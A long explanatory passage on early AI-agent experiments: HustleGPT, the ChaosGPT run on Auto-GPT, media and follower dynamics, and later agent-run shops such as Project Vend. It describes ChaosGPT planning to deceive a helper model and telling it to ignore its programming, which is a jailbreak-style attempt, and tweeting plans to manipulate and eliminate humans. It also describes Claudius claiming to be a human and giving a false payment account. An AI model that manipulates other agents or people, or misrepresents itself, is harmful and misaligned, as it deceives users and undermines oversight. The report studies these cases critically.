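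The $130 from advertising counts as business income. Leaving out the investors' money and the Discord fees, and subtracting $36.16 for the domain name and hosting, Fall turned his $100 into $193.84. He nearly doubled his money in four days, legally and without manual labour, as the prompt demanded. But the advertisers were paying to reach people who had come to watch the experiment. GPT-4's plan to earn commissions on sustainable kitchen gadgets brought in nothing. Within days, The Decoder called HustleGPT "more of an advertising success than an entrepreneurial one".

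Mercury defended the result by saying that many new businesses without outside funding earn about as little in their first month. This would be more persuasive if HustleGPT's revenue had been growing, but it was $130 on the fourth day and still $130 a month later. By then the excitement had passed and Fall had put the project aside. The comparison also leaves out the money HustleGPT had from investors.

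### Where the money went

Fall knew that he owed people something. When Isenberg asked what scared him about HustleGPT, he said that people had sent him "real money", and that if the business made no profit he would have to tell them the robot had lost it all. He did not think it could lose the money. GPT-4 could not spend any without him, so only Fall could lose it.

The recorded spending comes to about $77 at most, or 1% of the last balance. The domain name and hosting cost $36.16 or $37.16, and the Facebook and Instagram advertisements would have added $40 if Fall bought them. He also had freelancers to pay. The web developer worked for a share of revenue, but the content writers' pay is unknown, and Mercury does not report whether Fall paid his part-time helpers in April.

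The last balance given in the press accounts is from 18 March. Ten days later Stone still put the figure at more than $7,000, and Dupré used about the same amount when she wrote about the dead website months later. She wrote that it was unclear whether the money had ever gone into the business.

In April, followers accused Fall of grifting, but he published no accounts that could confirm or refute the charge. He may have spent the money on freelancers or on Makeshift, returned it, or kept it. None of the coverage mentions a refund or a payment to an investor. At the revenue Fall reported, he would have owed the two investors he itemised less than $8 between them, assuming both had bought a share of revenue.

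## The recorded run of ChaosGPT, step by step

### A program for making money

Fall carried out GPT-4's instructions by hand. On 16 March 2023, the day after Fall's first tweet, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Entrepreneur-GPT, a program he hoped could do this kind of work with little human help. He later renamed it Auto-GPT. According to Know Your Meme's entry on *Auto-GPT*, he wanted to give GPT-4 autonomy and see whether it could thrive in business.

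*The HustleGPT Challenge* (2023), AI Co-Founded's public list of attempts at Fall's experiment, directly connects the two episodes. Its 202 ventures include Green Gadget Guru and "EntrepreneurGPT", which is described as "Autonomous GPT-4" and listed with Richards's Twitter handle. The entry links to a tweet posted on 16 March, according to the timestamp encoded in the tweet's identification number. AI Co-Founded marked the project as for-profit and unfinished, and did not count it among the 27 ventures that had made at least a dollar.

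Someone who followed HustleGPT closely regarded Richards's program as part of the same craze. That does not prove that Richards got the idea from Fall, because GPT-4 was two days old and many people were wondering whether it could make them money.

Few people noticed *Auto-GPT* until 30 March, when Richards posted a demonstration and announced that users could now give the AI "whatever task you like". By 3 April it was the top trending project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. ChaosGPT's operator published the first video two days later. The README that accompanied the new demonstration still described *Auto-GPT* as a program that developed and managed businesses "to increase net worth". Its standard example had three goals: increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses. ChaosGPT was a modified copy of this program with different goals.

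### One cycle of the program

The project's files include a log of an early Entrepreneur-GPT run, titled *Adds the 3rd message log file to the repository*. Its prompt gives the model a role and the goals of increasing its net worth and running businesses autonomously. It lists twelve commands, such as searching Google, summarising a web page, saving a note, starting another copy of GPT-4 and registering an account on a website. The prompt also supplies a Gmail address and Twitter and GitHub accounts, which a person had presumably opened beforehand.

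The model had to reply in a fixed format, with a command, a thought, the reasoning behind it, a long-term plan and self-criticism. Its first command was a search for simple and profitable online business ideas. The reasoning was that it needed to find an opportunity, the plan was to pick an idea and develop it, and the criticism was that the idea had to be legal as well as simple. The search results came back as a new message, and the model replied in the same format.

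In this log, the command comes before the reasoning. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can influence only later ones. The written reasoning therefore could not have guided the command it explains, and is closer to a justification added afterwards, although it could influence the next command. In the ChaosGPT video the thoughts appear first, but that may only be the order in which the software printed them. Vice called the video a window into the "internal logic" of chatbots, but this text cannot show that much.

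The log contains sixteen replies from the model before both sides fall silent.

| Content of the model's reply | Number |
|---|---|
| Saving or rewriting a note | 6 |
| Starting another copy of GPT-4 to answer a question | 3 |
| A command that was not on the list | 2 |
| No command at all | 2 |
| Searching Google | 1 |
| Summarising a web page | 1 |
| Registering an account | 1 |

The result was a plan for a blog with affiliate marketing, much like the one GPT-4 had given Fall, and an account to publish it on. The log contains no blog posts. Both invalid commands were items from the model's to-do list, such as "Evaluate and select ideas". The model entered these tasks as commands, but no tools for them existed, so it got errors.

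A person seems to have carried out at least some of the valid commands. When the model asked to register an account, it gave the username "IndieEntrepreneurshipGPT" and no website. The account in the reply was on Substack, a newsletter platform, and had a different name, "Indiepreneur-GPT". The two error messages also differ in their capitals and punctuation, which might mean that somebody typed them. If a person did carry out the commands, whoever ran this early version was doing roughly what Fall was doing that month, even though the model's prompt said it would have "no user assistance".

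By the end of March, the software could execute commands itself, with the user's approval. According to the README of *Auto-GPT*, the user typed "NEXT COMMAND" after each action to let the program continue, or "exit" to end the run. Continuous mode removed this step. The README advised against using it because the AI might run forever or do things that the user would not normally authorise. The user could still stop the program with Ctrl+C.

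### What the operator supplied

A user sets up Auto-GPT by entering a name, a role and up to five goals. The operator of ChaosGPT used all five places. According to The Decoder, the role was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". These were the goals:

1. Destroy humanity.
2. Establish global dominance.
3. Cause chaos and destruction, for the AI's "own amusement or experimentation".
4. Control humanity through manipulation, using social media and other channels to brainwash followers.
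5. Attain immortality, by ensuring that the AI continues to exist, replicates and evolves.

The explanations attached to the last three come from Inquirer's *ChaosGPT 'Wants To Destroy Humanity'*. They read like science fiction, but the fourth helps explain the run. It describes social media as a means of control and implies that the AI has followers, so the program was following a suggestion in its instructions when it later turned to Twitter.

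The operator entered ChaosGPT's five goals before the model produced any text, but much of the coverage blurred this. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* began by saying the bot had "revealed its nefarious plans", although it acknowledged in the next sentence that somebody had commanded the bot to pursue the goals.

It is less clear why the model accepted the role. In Concha's account of the HustleGPT experiment, GPT-4 refused to play a ruthless entrepreneur who wanted to take over the world. ChaosGPT's model accepted a worse character and stayed in it. The operator may have been using a different model, and the setting was certainly different. Fall was using a chat, where a refusal is an acceptable answer. Auto-GPT's prompt combined the role with commands and required a reply in a fixed format that had no place for a refusal.

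The operator also chose continuous mode. According to Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT*, the video starts with code that shows this setting, and Inquirer reports that the user confirmed the activation. Vice explained that in this mode the program would run until it accomplished its task. It could not do that with Google searches, so in practice the run would last until the operator stopped it, the software crashed or the money for the model ran out.

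ChaosGPT also depended on its operator for money, because it needed a paid OpenAI account to run. Auto-GPT itself was free, but every cycle sent text to OpenAI's model through its API, and OpenAI charged the owner of the API key. According to Richards's README, a full day of development could cost up to $20 in API fees, and users should set a spending limit.

The operator remained anonymous to the public. Vice refers only to "an anonymous programmer", and the YouTube channel and Twitter account were both named after the program. No interviews like Fall's exist for ChaosGPT, so we do not know how many versions of the goals the operator tried or whether an earlier run ended after two minutes with an error. We also do not know whether the operator meant ChaosGPT as a warning, a joke or a way to get views. OpenAI could probably have identified the operator from the API account.

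### The run of 5 April

The video was titled "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". In its first output, the model proposed finding the most destructive weapons available to humans so that it could plan how to use them. Futurism quotes the three-step plan that followed: search for such weapons, "analyze the results and write an article on the topic", and then work the weapons into its long-term planning.

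The article is an odd step for a program meant to end the world, but the program was designed to run businesses, and its early log ended with a plan for a blog. It also relies on a language model, which can write about a weapon but can do little else with one. The coverage does not mention a finished article.

The search led to a news story about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and ChaosGPT recorded the finding. According to Vice, the model then decided to tweet about the bomb "to attract followers who are interested in destructive weapons". In the first tweet, posted at 9:21 a.m., ChaosGPT called the Tsar Bomba the most powerful nuclear device ever created and asked what would happen if it got hold of one. The tweet ended with three hashtags.

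ChaosGPT also started a second AI program, which ran on GPT-3.5, to do more research on deadly weapons. Judging by the early log, this seems more ordinary than several outlets made it sound when they described it as recruiting another AI. Starting helpers was one of the twelve standard commands, and the prompt told the model to seek advice from "other AI instances". Entrepreneur-GPT had used a helper to choose its blog's subject.

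This helper declined, saying it was focused only on peace. A helper in the early log received only the prompt that the main model wrote for it. If ChaosGPT's helper worked the same way, it received a request about deadly weapons from a stranger and had not taken on the role of a power-hungry AI. OpenAI had trained its models to refuse many such requests.

The main model then produced a plan to deceive the helper and sent it an instruction to ignore its programming. This part of the run is the hardest to trace to a human instruction. The operator had asked for a manipulative character, but as far as the coverage shows, nobody had told the program to manipulate its own helper or explained how. But users had been trying the same trick on chatbots for months, and descriptions of it were easy to find online. The attempt failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

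The refusal probably made little difference to the outcome. Auto-GPT's README lists its helpers under "text generation". A helper that complied would have returned a few paragraphs about weapons, drawn from the same kind of public text the main program was already finding.

The model next concluded that it needed more power before it could have such a weapon, and that manipulating people was the best way to get it. The Decoder noted with some amusement that the plan was to do this legally. A likely explanation is that the operator left in a line from the early Entrepreneur-GPT prompt calling for simple strategies "with no legal complications".

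The second tweet appeared at 9:36, fifteen minutes after the first. It said that human beings were among "the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and that "we must eliminate them" before they did more harm to the planet. The model had generated a rationale beforehand, which was that such a claim would stir people's emotions and make it easier to win them over to its violent plans. The tweet seems unlikely to persuade anyone, since its readers would be supporting their own elimination.

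### Who posted the tweets

Vice described ChaosGPT as sending the tweets itself. That is plausible, but none of the coverage explains how the program could reach Twitter. Auto-GPT's README lists "access to popular websites and platforms" among its features, but no function for posting tweets. According to Know Your Meme's summary, the video's description called ChaosGPT a modified version of Auto-GPT. The operator may have added a command for tweeting or copied the model's text into Twitter by hand.

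On 9 April the account answered people who had commented on its earlier posts, and the form of these tweets offers a clue to whether a person or a program posted them. Know Your Meme reproduces two of the tweets, each addressed to two different users. One tells a user that ChaosGPT's programming is "flawless", then praises another for recognising its superiority. A person would normally reply under each comment, whereas a program that can only publish new tweets would have to write the usernames into the text, as these tweets do.

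This makes it more likely that the software did the posting, but does not prove it. The operator could have pasted the output in unchanged to stay faithful to it. The early Entrepreneur-GPT log also shows how easily a person can stand in for a tool. The model receives a message that an account now exists, and its replies would not reveal who created it. The operator's modified code or the program's activity log would show who did the posting, but the coverage cites neither.

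In either case, the operator had work to do first, because somebody had to open the @chaos_gpt account and software can post to an account only after its owner gives it access. No report describes ChaosGPT registering the account itself. The program also needed a way to read the comments it answered on 9 April, so the operator must have either given it a second connection to Twitter or passed the comments to it.

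The model probably wrote the tweets. They match the plans it produced on screen, and the operator would have gained little by rewriting them. But the operator may have left duller tweets unpublished.

### Which model ran

The Decoder reported that ChaosGPT used GPT-3.5, but IFLScience quoted Auto-GPT's own description of the program as "driven by GPT-4". That description applied to the software in general. The README also offered a setting that ran the whole program on GPT-3.5, for people without API access to GPT-4. OpenAI had a waitlist for GPT-4, so many early users must have needed this setting.

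Vice reported that the helper ran on GPT-3.5, but the main program could still have run on GPT-4, because Auto-GPT could use two models at once. Its README lists GPT-4 for generating text and GPT-3.5 for summarising files. As Know Your Meme summarises it, the video's description names the API but no model.

GPT-3.5 is still the better guess. The Decoder is the only one of these outlets to name a model for this particular program, whereas IFLScience was repeating a general description. The Decoder does not explain how it knew. It may have taken the name from the screen or assumed that the whole program used the helper's model.

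### The second video

A few days later the operator posted another video, "ChaosGPT: Hidden Message". Vice reports that the model now ranked its goals by its resources, chose to start with the more achievable ones, and settled on controlling humanity through manipulation. According to its output, destroying humanity might take power and resources "which I currently do not have".

The new plan was to analyse the comments on the earlier tweets, answer them with a tweet that would encourage supporters, and then research manipulation techniques. The model's output described Twitter as a place where it could manipulate people while concealing its true intentions. The account then tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed" and that people without conviction were the most vulnerable to manipulation, with the hashtag #Domination. Vice observed that this tweet did nothing to conceal those intentions.

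The model failed because it had to write tweets in the voice of a manipulative villain, and villains in fiction tend to announce themselves. A skilled manipulator would not have mentioned manipulation in the tweet, but then the account would have looked like any other and the video would have been dull. The output suited an audience that had come to watch an evil AI, whether or not the operator planned this.

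The second video does not show that ChaosGPT had been working without interruption since 5 April. In the thread *ChaosGPT* on OpenAI's community forum, a commenter asked how anyone knew that the program was still running, since it was basically a copy of Auto-GPT that would stop when somebody turned off the laptop. The commenter was guessing, without having seen the operator's setup, but the question was fair because the public saw two recordings and some tweets, with days in between. The operator could have started a new run for the second video and supplied the earlier tweets as text.

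### Why nothing dangerous followed

ChaosGPT's searches found only public information, such as the name of a bomb from a news story. Its plan began with finding the most destructive weapon, but the remaining steps would have required materials, money and people, which it could not get from a search engine.

It also had no tools for doing harm directly. *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, stated that ChaosGPT was neither intelligent enough nor equipped to use such weapons, and that the most harm it could do was tweet about the bomb. The newsletter does not distinguish the effects of these two shortcomings, and they can't be distinguished from the video either. A far more capable model with the same tools would still have had no weapon, although it might have written better tweets or made better use of its ability to run code. The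 commenter on OpenAI's forum pointed out that passwords protect most critical systems and that ChaosGPT had no particular advantage in breaking into them, and nothing in the coverage suggests that it tried.

Memory was another limit. The model had no record of earlier steps except what the software sent it in each cycle, and Entrepreneur-GPT's prompt limited its memory to 6,000 words. In the log, a note about the blog's subject appears in the list of saved notes, is missing from the next full prompt, and returns only after the model writes it again. The model used six of its sixteen replies to manage its notes.

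Early users of the software ran into similar trouble with much easier goals. On AutoGPT's GitHub discussion page, one user described trying to have it write an automated trading program. It gathered information and tested some ideas but always crashed before finishing, and his other large projects ended in bugs or got stuck in a loop. Another user, after four days of testing, complained about excessive "thinking, doubting, and running in circles". He got better results when he gave AutoGPT a detailed template, although it tended to stray from that too.

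These anecdotes come from people who installed experimental software within weeks of its release, and some of the failures may have been ordinary programming errors. But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached much the same view after looking at users' reports. In *On AutoGPT*, he wrote that the program tended to get distracted, confused or "caught in a loop", and to leave things half-finished. He made a partial exception for market research, where some people found it faster than using GPT-4 in the usual way.

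ChaosGPT searched the web for information about a bomb and summarised the results, which is also most of what market research involves. This was the part of the run in which the tools and the model's abilities suited the goal, and it produced a note and a tweet.

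## Where the followers came from

Green Gadget Guru sold nothing and ChaosGPT produced little besides tweets, yet both projects found an audience within days. The surviving follower counts are observational evidence, so they cannot show how many people would have followed either project without the news coverage. The timing still rules out some explanations, since an article cannot have attracted people who were already following before it was published.

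### Fall's followers

| Date (March 2023) | Fall's Twitter followers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15, before the first tweet | 3,713 | Fall's tweet of 19 March, reproduced by Know Your Meme |
| 16, morning | About 14,000 | The starting count plus the 10,000 or so that Fall told The Startup Ideas Podcast he gained overnight |
| About 18 | 82,000 | Concha |
| 19 | 87,903 | Fall's tweet of that day |
| 19 | More than 96,000 | Mollman |
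| By about 25 | More than 100,000 | Mercury |

The two counts for 19 March conflict. Mollman's article is timestamped 9:14 a.m. and the screenshot of Fall's tweet 3:21 p.m., so the lower number seems to be the later one. But Twitter displays times in the viewer's time zone, and Fall may have noted his count some hours before he posted it. He gained 84,190 followers in just under four days, or about 940 an hour, so a nine-hour difference would be enough to explain the gap. This rate fits his recollection on the First Class Founders podcast that for the first three or four days he saw about 100 new followers every time he refreshed his notifications. At 940 an hour, that means refreshing every six or seven minutes.

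Nearly all of this growth came from one tweet. Fall's first message had 20 million views and about 95,000 likes after five days, according to Know Your Meme. A later count, in First Class Founders' *The Viral AI Experiment That Took Twitter by Storm*, was only slightly higher, at 22.6 million views and 103,800 likes. On The Startup Ideas Podcast, Fall and host Greg Isenberg spoke of 20 million people, but Twitter counts a view each time it shows someone a tweet, so one person can account for several views. Fall gained about one follower for every 240 views.

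Twitter users were spreading the message before press coverage contributed much. Isenberg noticed that when it had about 100 likes, it already had 45 retweets, which he considered an extraordinary ratio and a sign that it would go viral. By the time of Know Your Meme's count, it had about 15 retweets for every 100 likes, a third of the early ratio.

Boing Boing covered the experiment on 16 March, the day after it began. Fall recorded his interview with Isenberg about 48 hours after the first tweet, just after appearing on CNN. The tweet already had 20 million views by then, so television cannot explain them. The broadcast may have brought in some of the followers he gained over the next day or two, but there is no count from just before it. Mollman's article appeared on the fourth day and was about Fall's sudden popularity, so in that case the audience attracted the press. Growth then slowed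 while the coverage continued. If Mercury's "100,000+" is close to the true number, Fall gained only a few thousand followers in the six days after 19 March, fewer than on his first night.

Landymore remarked that it "certainly helps to already have a sizeable Twitter following". Fall had one when the article came out, but he had only 3,713 followers when he posted the first tweet. They did include people with larger audiences, such as Isenberg, and a few followers like that can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones.

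Fall attributed his new followers to the invitation to "follow along" at the end of the tweet. He told Isenberg that he had never seen a single thread turn so many readers into followers, and that people saw the story developing in real time and took the words literally. This is plausible, because following Fall was the easiest way to find out whether GPT-4 would lose the $100. However, he inferred it afterward from one success, and plenty of people end their tweets with the same invitation and gain no followers.

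Isenberg thought people liked the reversal of roles, with a man asking a robot for permission. Mollman suggested that watching someone use a popular AI tool could be entertaining in the same way as watching others play video games on YouTube. GPT-4 was also one day old, and many people were curious about what it could do. All three probably helped, but the follower counts don't show how much each contributed.

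### ChaosGPT's followers

ChaosGPT had almost no audience before reporters found it.

| Date (April 2023) | Event | Twitter followers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The first video and the first two tweets appear. | Not recorded |
| 6 | Vice takes screenshots for its article. | 19 |
| 7 | Vice and Dexerto, a gaming and internet news site, publish their stories. | Not recorded |
| 9 | The account answers people who commented on its tweets. | Not recorded |
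| 11–12 | At least four more outlets publish stories. | Not recorded |
| Undated, after the second video | Vice publishes a follow-up. | About 2,600 |
| Undated | IFLScience publishes its article. | Over 7,000 |

Know Your Meme dates Vice's first article to 7 April, but the article describes the video as posted "yesterday", and its image files are dated 6 April. The count of 19 followers therefore probably comes from the day before publication, when the account was about a day old.

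The account grew from 19 followers to several thousand after the first articles, so the press probably drew the audience. Some outlets also sent readers to the account. The Decoder ended its article by suggesting that anyone who wanted to witness the subjugation of humanity should follow the project on Twitter and YouTube.

The view counts of the first two tweets also suggest that press coverage drew people to the account, which had hardly any followers when it posted them. About a week later, according to Know Your Meme, the tweet about the Tsar Bomba had 34,000 views and the tweet about eliminating humanity had 111,800. Vice had quoted the second tweet in its article, and Eliaçık (2023) had embedded it in *Meet ChaosGPT*, on the technology site Dataconomy. But the second tweet was also more shocking, so Twitter users may have shared it for the same reason that reporters chose it.

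People could also have found the account in other ways. The YouTube video had over 119,000 views in its first week, and its description linked to the Twitter account. Before Vice's article came out, someone had posted the video on Auto-GPT's Discord server with the comment "This is not funny." TikTok users made clips about it. Auto-GPT itself was the most popular new project on GitHub that week, which could have led reporters and followers to ChaosGPT independently of each other. A new account also starts with almost no followers, whatever makes it grow later. Daily follower counts would help, because a jump within hours of Vice's article would be hard to explain any other way. But only three counts survive, and two are undated.

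The highest of the three counts, IFLScience's "over 7,000", is a minimum for the peak, because the account may have kept growing until Twitter removed it. A commenter on OpenAI's community forum was "surprised but not-surprised" that Twitter had banned ChaosGPT. The commenter thought the account should have been safe because it was obviously a joke and had published its secret reasoning. The comment doesn't give the date of the ban or Twitter's reason. Tweets about eliminating humanity could have broken a rule against violent threats, and an automated account that addresses strangers by name could have looked like spam, but both are guesses. Know Your Meme and IFLScience don't mention a ban, perhaps because they wrote before it happened.

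### What the headlines claimed

Many of the articles that followed Vice's presented the operator's goals as ChaosGPT's own desires. Das (2023) gave the clearest example in *Meet ChatGPT's evil cousin ChaosGPT, who wants to bomb humans into oblivion*, published on the Indian news site Firstpost, and wrote that it also wanted to rule humanity and become immortal. Eliaçık called it "bent on world domination". The operator had typed in world domination and immortality as goals, and ChaosGPT's only steps toward bombing anyone were a Google search and a tweet.

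NDTV's *New AI Tool ChaosGPT Gains Prominence, Tweets Plan To Destroy Humanity* reported that people had set the goals, but called them "experts". This makes the video sound like a laboratory test, though its maker is known only through an anonymous YouTube channel.

Other articles contradicted their own headlines. *AI bot tweets out plan to 'eliminate' humanity* (Hawkins, 2023), published on the technology site BGR, reported that ChaosGPT had found no AI allies, that its tweet about the bomb "ultimately didn't go anywhere" and that the program eventually gave up. The tweet in the headline stated an intention but no plan. IFLScience began by regretting to inform readers that an AI program was trying to destroy humanity "right now, as you read this", but near the end called the attempts "pretty laughable". Inquirer put the bot's wish to destroy humanity in its headline, then asked in the text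 whether the bot was just following its user.

The coverage of Fall was milder but had the same problem. Windows Central's headline was "ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed", though the article said that Fall carried out the advice. Landymore's headline was more accurate because it described a man starting a business by doing what ChatGPT told him. Vice's first headline also began with a person, "Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'".

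A headline about an evil machine probably attracts more readers than one about a program that looked up a bomb, and some of those readers presumably followed the account to see more. None of the counts shows how many did, or whether they read past the headline.

### Fans, spectators and supporters

People follow an account because they are interested in the person behind it, want to see what happens next, or share its aims. Twitter's follower count combines all of these people with critics, reporters and automated accounts, so it is weak evidence of why people followed. View counts are even weaker evidence, since a view requires no decision by the reader.

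Most of the 3,713 people who followed Fall before the experiment presumably knew him or liked his work, but most of the 84,000 who arrived in the next four days seem to have come for the experiment. His tweet of 19 March celebrating his new followers got 424 likes, about one for every 200 followers, while the first message had over 95,000. One person replied that the publicity had made the experiment less interesting, but that he was "still following". In April, when Fall put his other work first, The Hustle reported that many followers were angry, which would be odd if they had come for Fall himself. But the new followers were following his personal account, so he kept them when the project stopped.

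Dupré recalled that enthusiasts on Instagram said Fall had gone "god mode". They may have become fans of his or hoped to copy him. Membership of his Discord server is a better measure of how many people wanted to copy him, because joining took more effort than following and usually cost $5. On 19 March the server had about one member for every 59 of his Twitter followers. Fall told Isenberg that some members posted hourly updates on their own businesses. These members supported the goal of making money with GPT-4, though mostly for themselves. The investors and freelancers contributed money or work to Fall's own project.

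ChaosGPT's operator was anonymous, so people couldn't follow it because of who ran it. They must have come for the spectacle or the goal, and their recorded behaviour strongly suggests the spectacle. On OpenAI's forum, one user who followed the account called it "pure genius", others compared it to a cartoon villain from South Park, and somebody welcomed "our AI overlords". Another user made a flowchart of how ChaosGPT could take over the world and said they were having fun.

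Judging by the account's replies on 9 April, one commenter had expressed concern, two had played along as supporters, and a fourth had announced some kind of resistance with an ally. At least one of the supporters seems to have been joking, since they had apparently offered to shed their humanity.

The way people shared the tweets also suggests commentary more than support. On Twitter, a plain retweet passes a message on unchanged, while a quote adds the user's own words. ChaosGPT's tweet about eliminating humanity had 140 quotes and 126 retweets, whereas Fall's first message had about four retweets for every quote. It is unclear from these counts whether the people quoting ChaosGPT were mocking it, criticising it or agreeing with it.

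Vice, IFLScience and Know Your Meme do not describe anyone doing more for ChaosGPT than talking to it and sharing its posts. Someone may have secretly taken its side without telling a reporter, but the tweets gave a supporter little to act on. The most specific request in the tweets Know Your Meme reproduces was to embrace the cause and "spread the message to others". IFLScience worried that such a bot, or a more powerful successor, could still influence some people, and pointed to a Google engineer who had hired a lawyer for his employer's chatbot. His case shows that a person may act on behalf of a program, but he had talked with the chatbot at length and believed it had interests of its own, while ChaosGPT's followers mostly saw a few tweets.

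A user on OpenAI's forum demanded that somebody shut ChaosGPT down immediately, in case it found a way to hack into a country's nuclear weapons. Others replied that GPT-4 was a worse hacker than a human professional. The user was not reassured, and wrote that they had opposed the proposed six-month pause in developing advanced AI but now supported it because of ChaosGPT.

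## Repeat attempts and later tests with real money

Fall ran his experiment once, and other people supplied most of the money, so his case is weak evidence of how well a language model can run a business. About two hundred similar ventures appeared within two weeks. Starting in 2025, companies and researchers had AI agents run shops and fundraisers, and published at least part of what the humans did.

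### The HustleGPT challenge

The developer AI Co-Founded kept a public list of attempts, which grew from 30 participants to almost 90 in its early days. *The HustleGPT Challenge* had reached 202 ventures by about 28 March 2023, when the list moved to its own website. Of these, 27 were marked as having made at least a dollar. To get the mark, a participant had to contact the developer and send proof of one sale or donation, such as a screenshot or an invoice.

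Many of the 27 sold things that one person can make on a computer in a few days, such as printable colouring books, code snippets and spreadsheet templates. Some of their customers were probably following the same craze, since the products included a guide to GPT-4 and advertising for other HustleGPT ventures. At least fifteen of the 202 ventures described themselves as eco-friendly or sustainable, including four pet businesses. Their founders may have copied Fall, or GPT-4 may have given similar answers to the same prompt, which the list included for anyone to use.

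The 13% share (27 of 202) can't be read as a success rate because participants chose whether to register. People who gave up after one evening probably never did, which inflates the share, though others may have earned something without sending a screenshot. The list also came too early to show how the ventures turned out. Most were less than two weeks old, and only two were marked as discontinued.

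The threshold is also a problem, because a dollar from a friend counted as much as a working business, and nobody had to report costs. Green Gadget Guru is marked as having met the threshold, though it never sold a product. Measuring the success rate would require choosing a group of people before they started, following them for a fixed period, and getting reports from all of them, including those who lost interest.

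The developer's own venture, ChatCode Tutor, offered scripts for learning to program with a chatbot. It had made no sales when the list had nearly 90 entries, but later appeared among the 27. According to *AI Co-Founded*, the developer's description of a later app, the trend lasted a few months and faded once people realised they still had to work to start a company.

Hazel Lim published one of the more detailed results in What The Hype, her newsletter about low-risk business ideas. She gave GPT-4 a budget of $1 and two weeks to build a start-up that she could sell for $500. The start-up was Savage Cards, a website that generated rude greeting cards. According to *How I Built a Startup with a $1 Budget Using ChatGPT4* (2023), GPT-4 helped with ideas and wrote the code, while Lim pasted the code into Google's scripting tool, set up a database, connected the other services and built the page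 that customers saw. Fixing errors took the longest. She had tried the same thing with GPT-3.5, but it could not write the code she needed.

Lim put the project up for sale at an event for software made with little or no programming. She reports in the second instalment of What The Hype that she received five offers and accepted one 20% above her target, so the price was about $600. By then the site had generated more than 480 cards and sent out 26 as PDFs. As in Fall's case, most of the money seems to have come from someone who wanted the project rather than from customers for its product. The $1 budget did not include two weeks of her time, and she already had newsletter subscribers and about 2,000 Twitter followers. She did not name the buyer, so her account is the only source for the price.

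### The Turbo token

The most lucrative project in this style that year was a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose appeal rests mainly on a joke. The coin's creator, a digital artist in Australia who calls himself Rhett Mankind, told GPT-4 that it was "MemeCoinGPT" and asked how to make a popular token with $69 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023, *This artist just made a memecoin*, Fortune).

GPT-4 gave him a list of steps, some possible names and a prompt for the logo. His Twitter followers chose the name TurboToadToken. Mankind could not program, and GPT-4 suggested that he learn the programming language he needed, which would have taken years. He asked whether it could write the code itself, and it did. Over several days he and GPT-4 worked through errors, with help from his followers.

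He then paid another $500 to launch the token. An automated trader immediately bought nearly the whole supply, and Mankind considered the project finished. His followers voted in a poll for him to continue. When he asked GPT-4 for a new approach, it suggested crowdfunding, in which investors would put up the money and receive tokens in proportion to their contributions. He relaunched the token as Turbo in late April, and by 10 May it had a market capitalisation of about $77 million.

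The crowdfunding idea was probably GPT-4's most valuable contribution, because it replaced Mankind's small budget with other people's money. But GPT-4 did not decide to continue after the failure, and it could not launch the token or buy any. The followers and investors contributed as much to the outcome as the code. One buyer told Fortune that the story behind Turbo had attracted his attention, and called it a case of "art meeting A.I."

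Market capitalisation is the current price multiplied by the number of tokens, here 69 billion, so it has the same weakness as Fall's $25,000 valuation. Mankind's share of just over 10% was worth about $7.7 million on paper, though selling it all at once would have pushed the price down. Fortune reports that he had sold enough to afford a house. The token had no product or revenue, so his profit came from buyers, some of whom may have lost money later.

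Turbo also made the news because its price rose. Someone who followed GPT-4's advice just as carefully and lost $569 would have been much less likely to appear in Fortune.

### An office shop under observation

In the later tests, the organisers chose the model, provided the tools and published results even when the business did badly.

| Test | Models | Money at the start | Human help | Result |
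|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase, early 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A cash balance | Restocking; acting as wholesaler | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | The existing shop | Checking purchases, deliveries, restocking, rescues | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Vending-Bench 2, one simulated year | Many | $500, simulated | None during the run | Far below the estimate for a good human strategy |
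| Andon Market, San Francisco, from April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | Lease, permits, shop work | Reportedly still losing money in September |
| Stockholm café, from April 2026 | Google Gemini | $21,000 | Preparing and serving food | $5,700 in sales and over $16,000 spent by mid-May |
| AI Village, 2025, 30 days | Claude, GPT and Gemini models | Donations only | Advice, moderation, donations | $1,984 for charity |
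| AI Village, 2026, similar hours | Newer models from the same families, later also Kimi | Donations only | Donations, but no human chat | $510 for charity |

Project Vend was a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to the prompt, partly reproduced in Willison's *Project Vend*, the model owned a vending machine, was to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

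According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat platform. Its email tool, meant for contacting wholesalers and requesting physical help, could not send real email. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the model, and its staff restocked the shop.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. For a time it told people to pay into an account that did not exist. It also claimed for a while to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver goods by hand.

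Anthropic partly blamed Claude's training to be helpful, which made it too willing to grant requests. Fall had noticed similar agreeableness in GPT-4. The customers made the test harder than running an ordinary shop, because many tried to trick the agent for fun, but also easier, because they worked in the same building and were curious about it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports a clear improvement. The organisers upgraded Claudius to newer models and gave it a web browser, customer records, payment links and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic thought one of the most effective changes was making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering customers.

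An AI chief executive called Seymour Cash was less useful. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. In one message urging Claudius to "execute with discipline", it wrote that sales were $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 target, but by its own figures the shortfall was $12,350.80.

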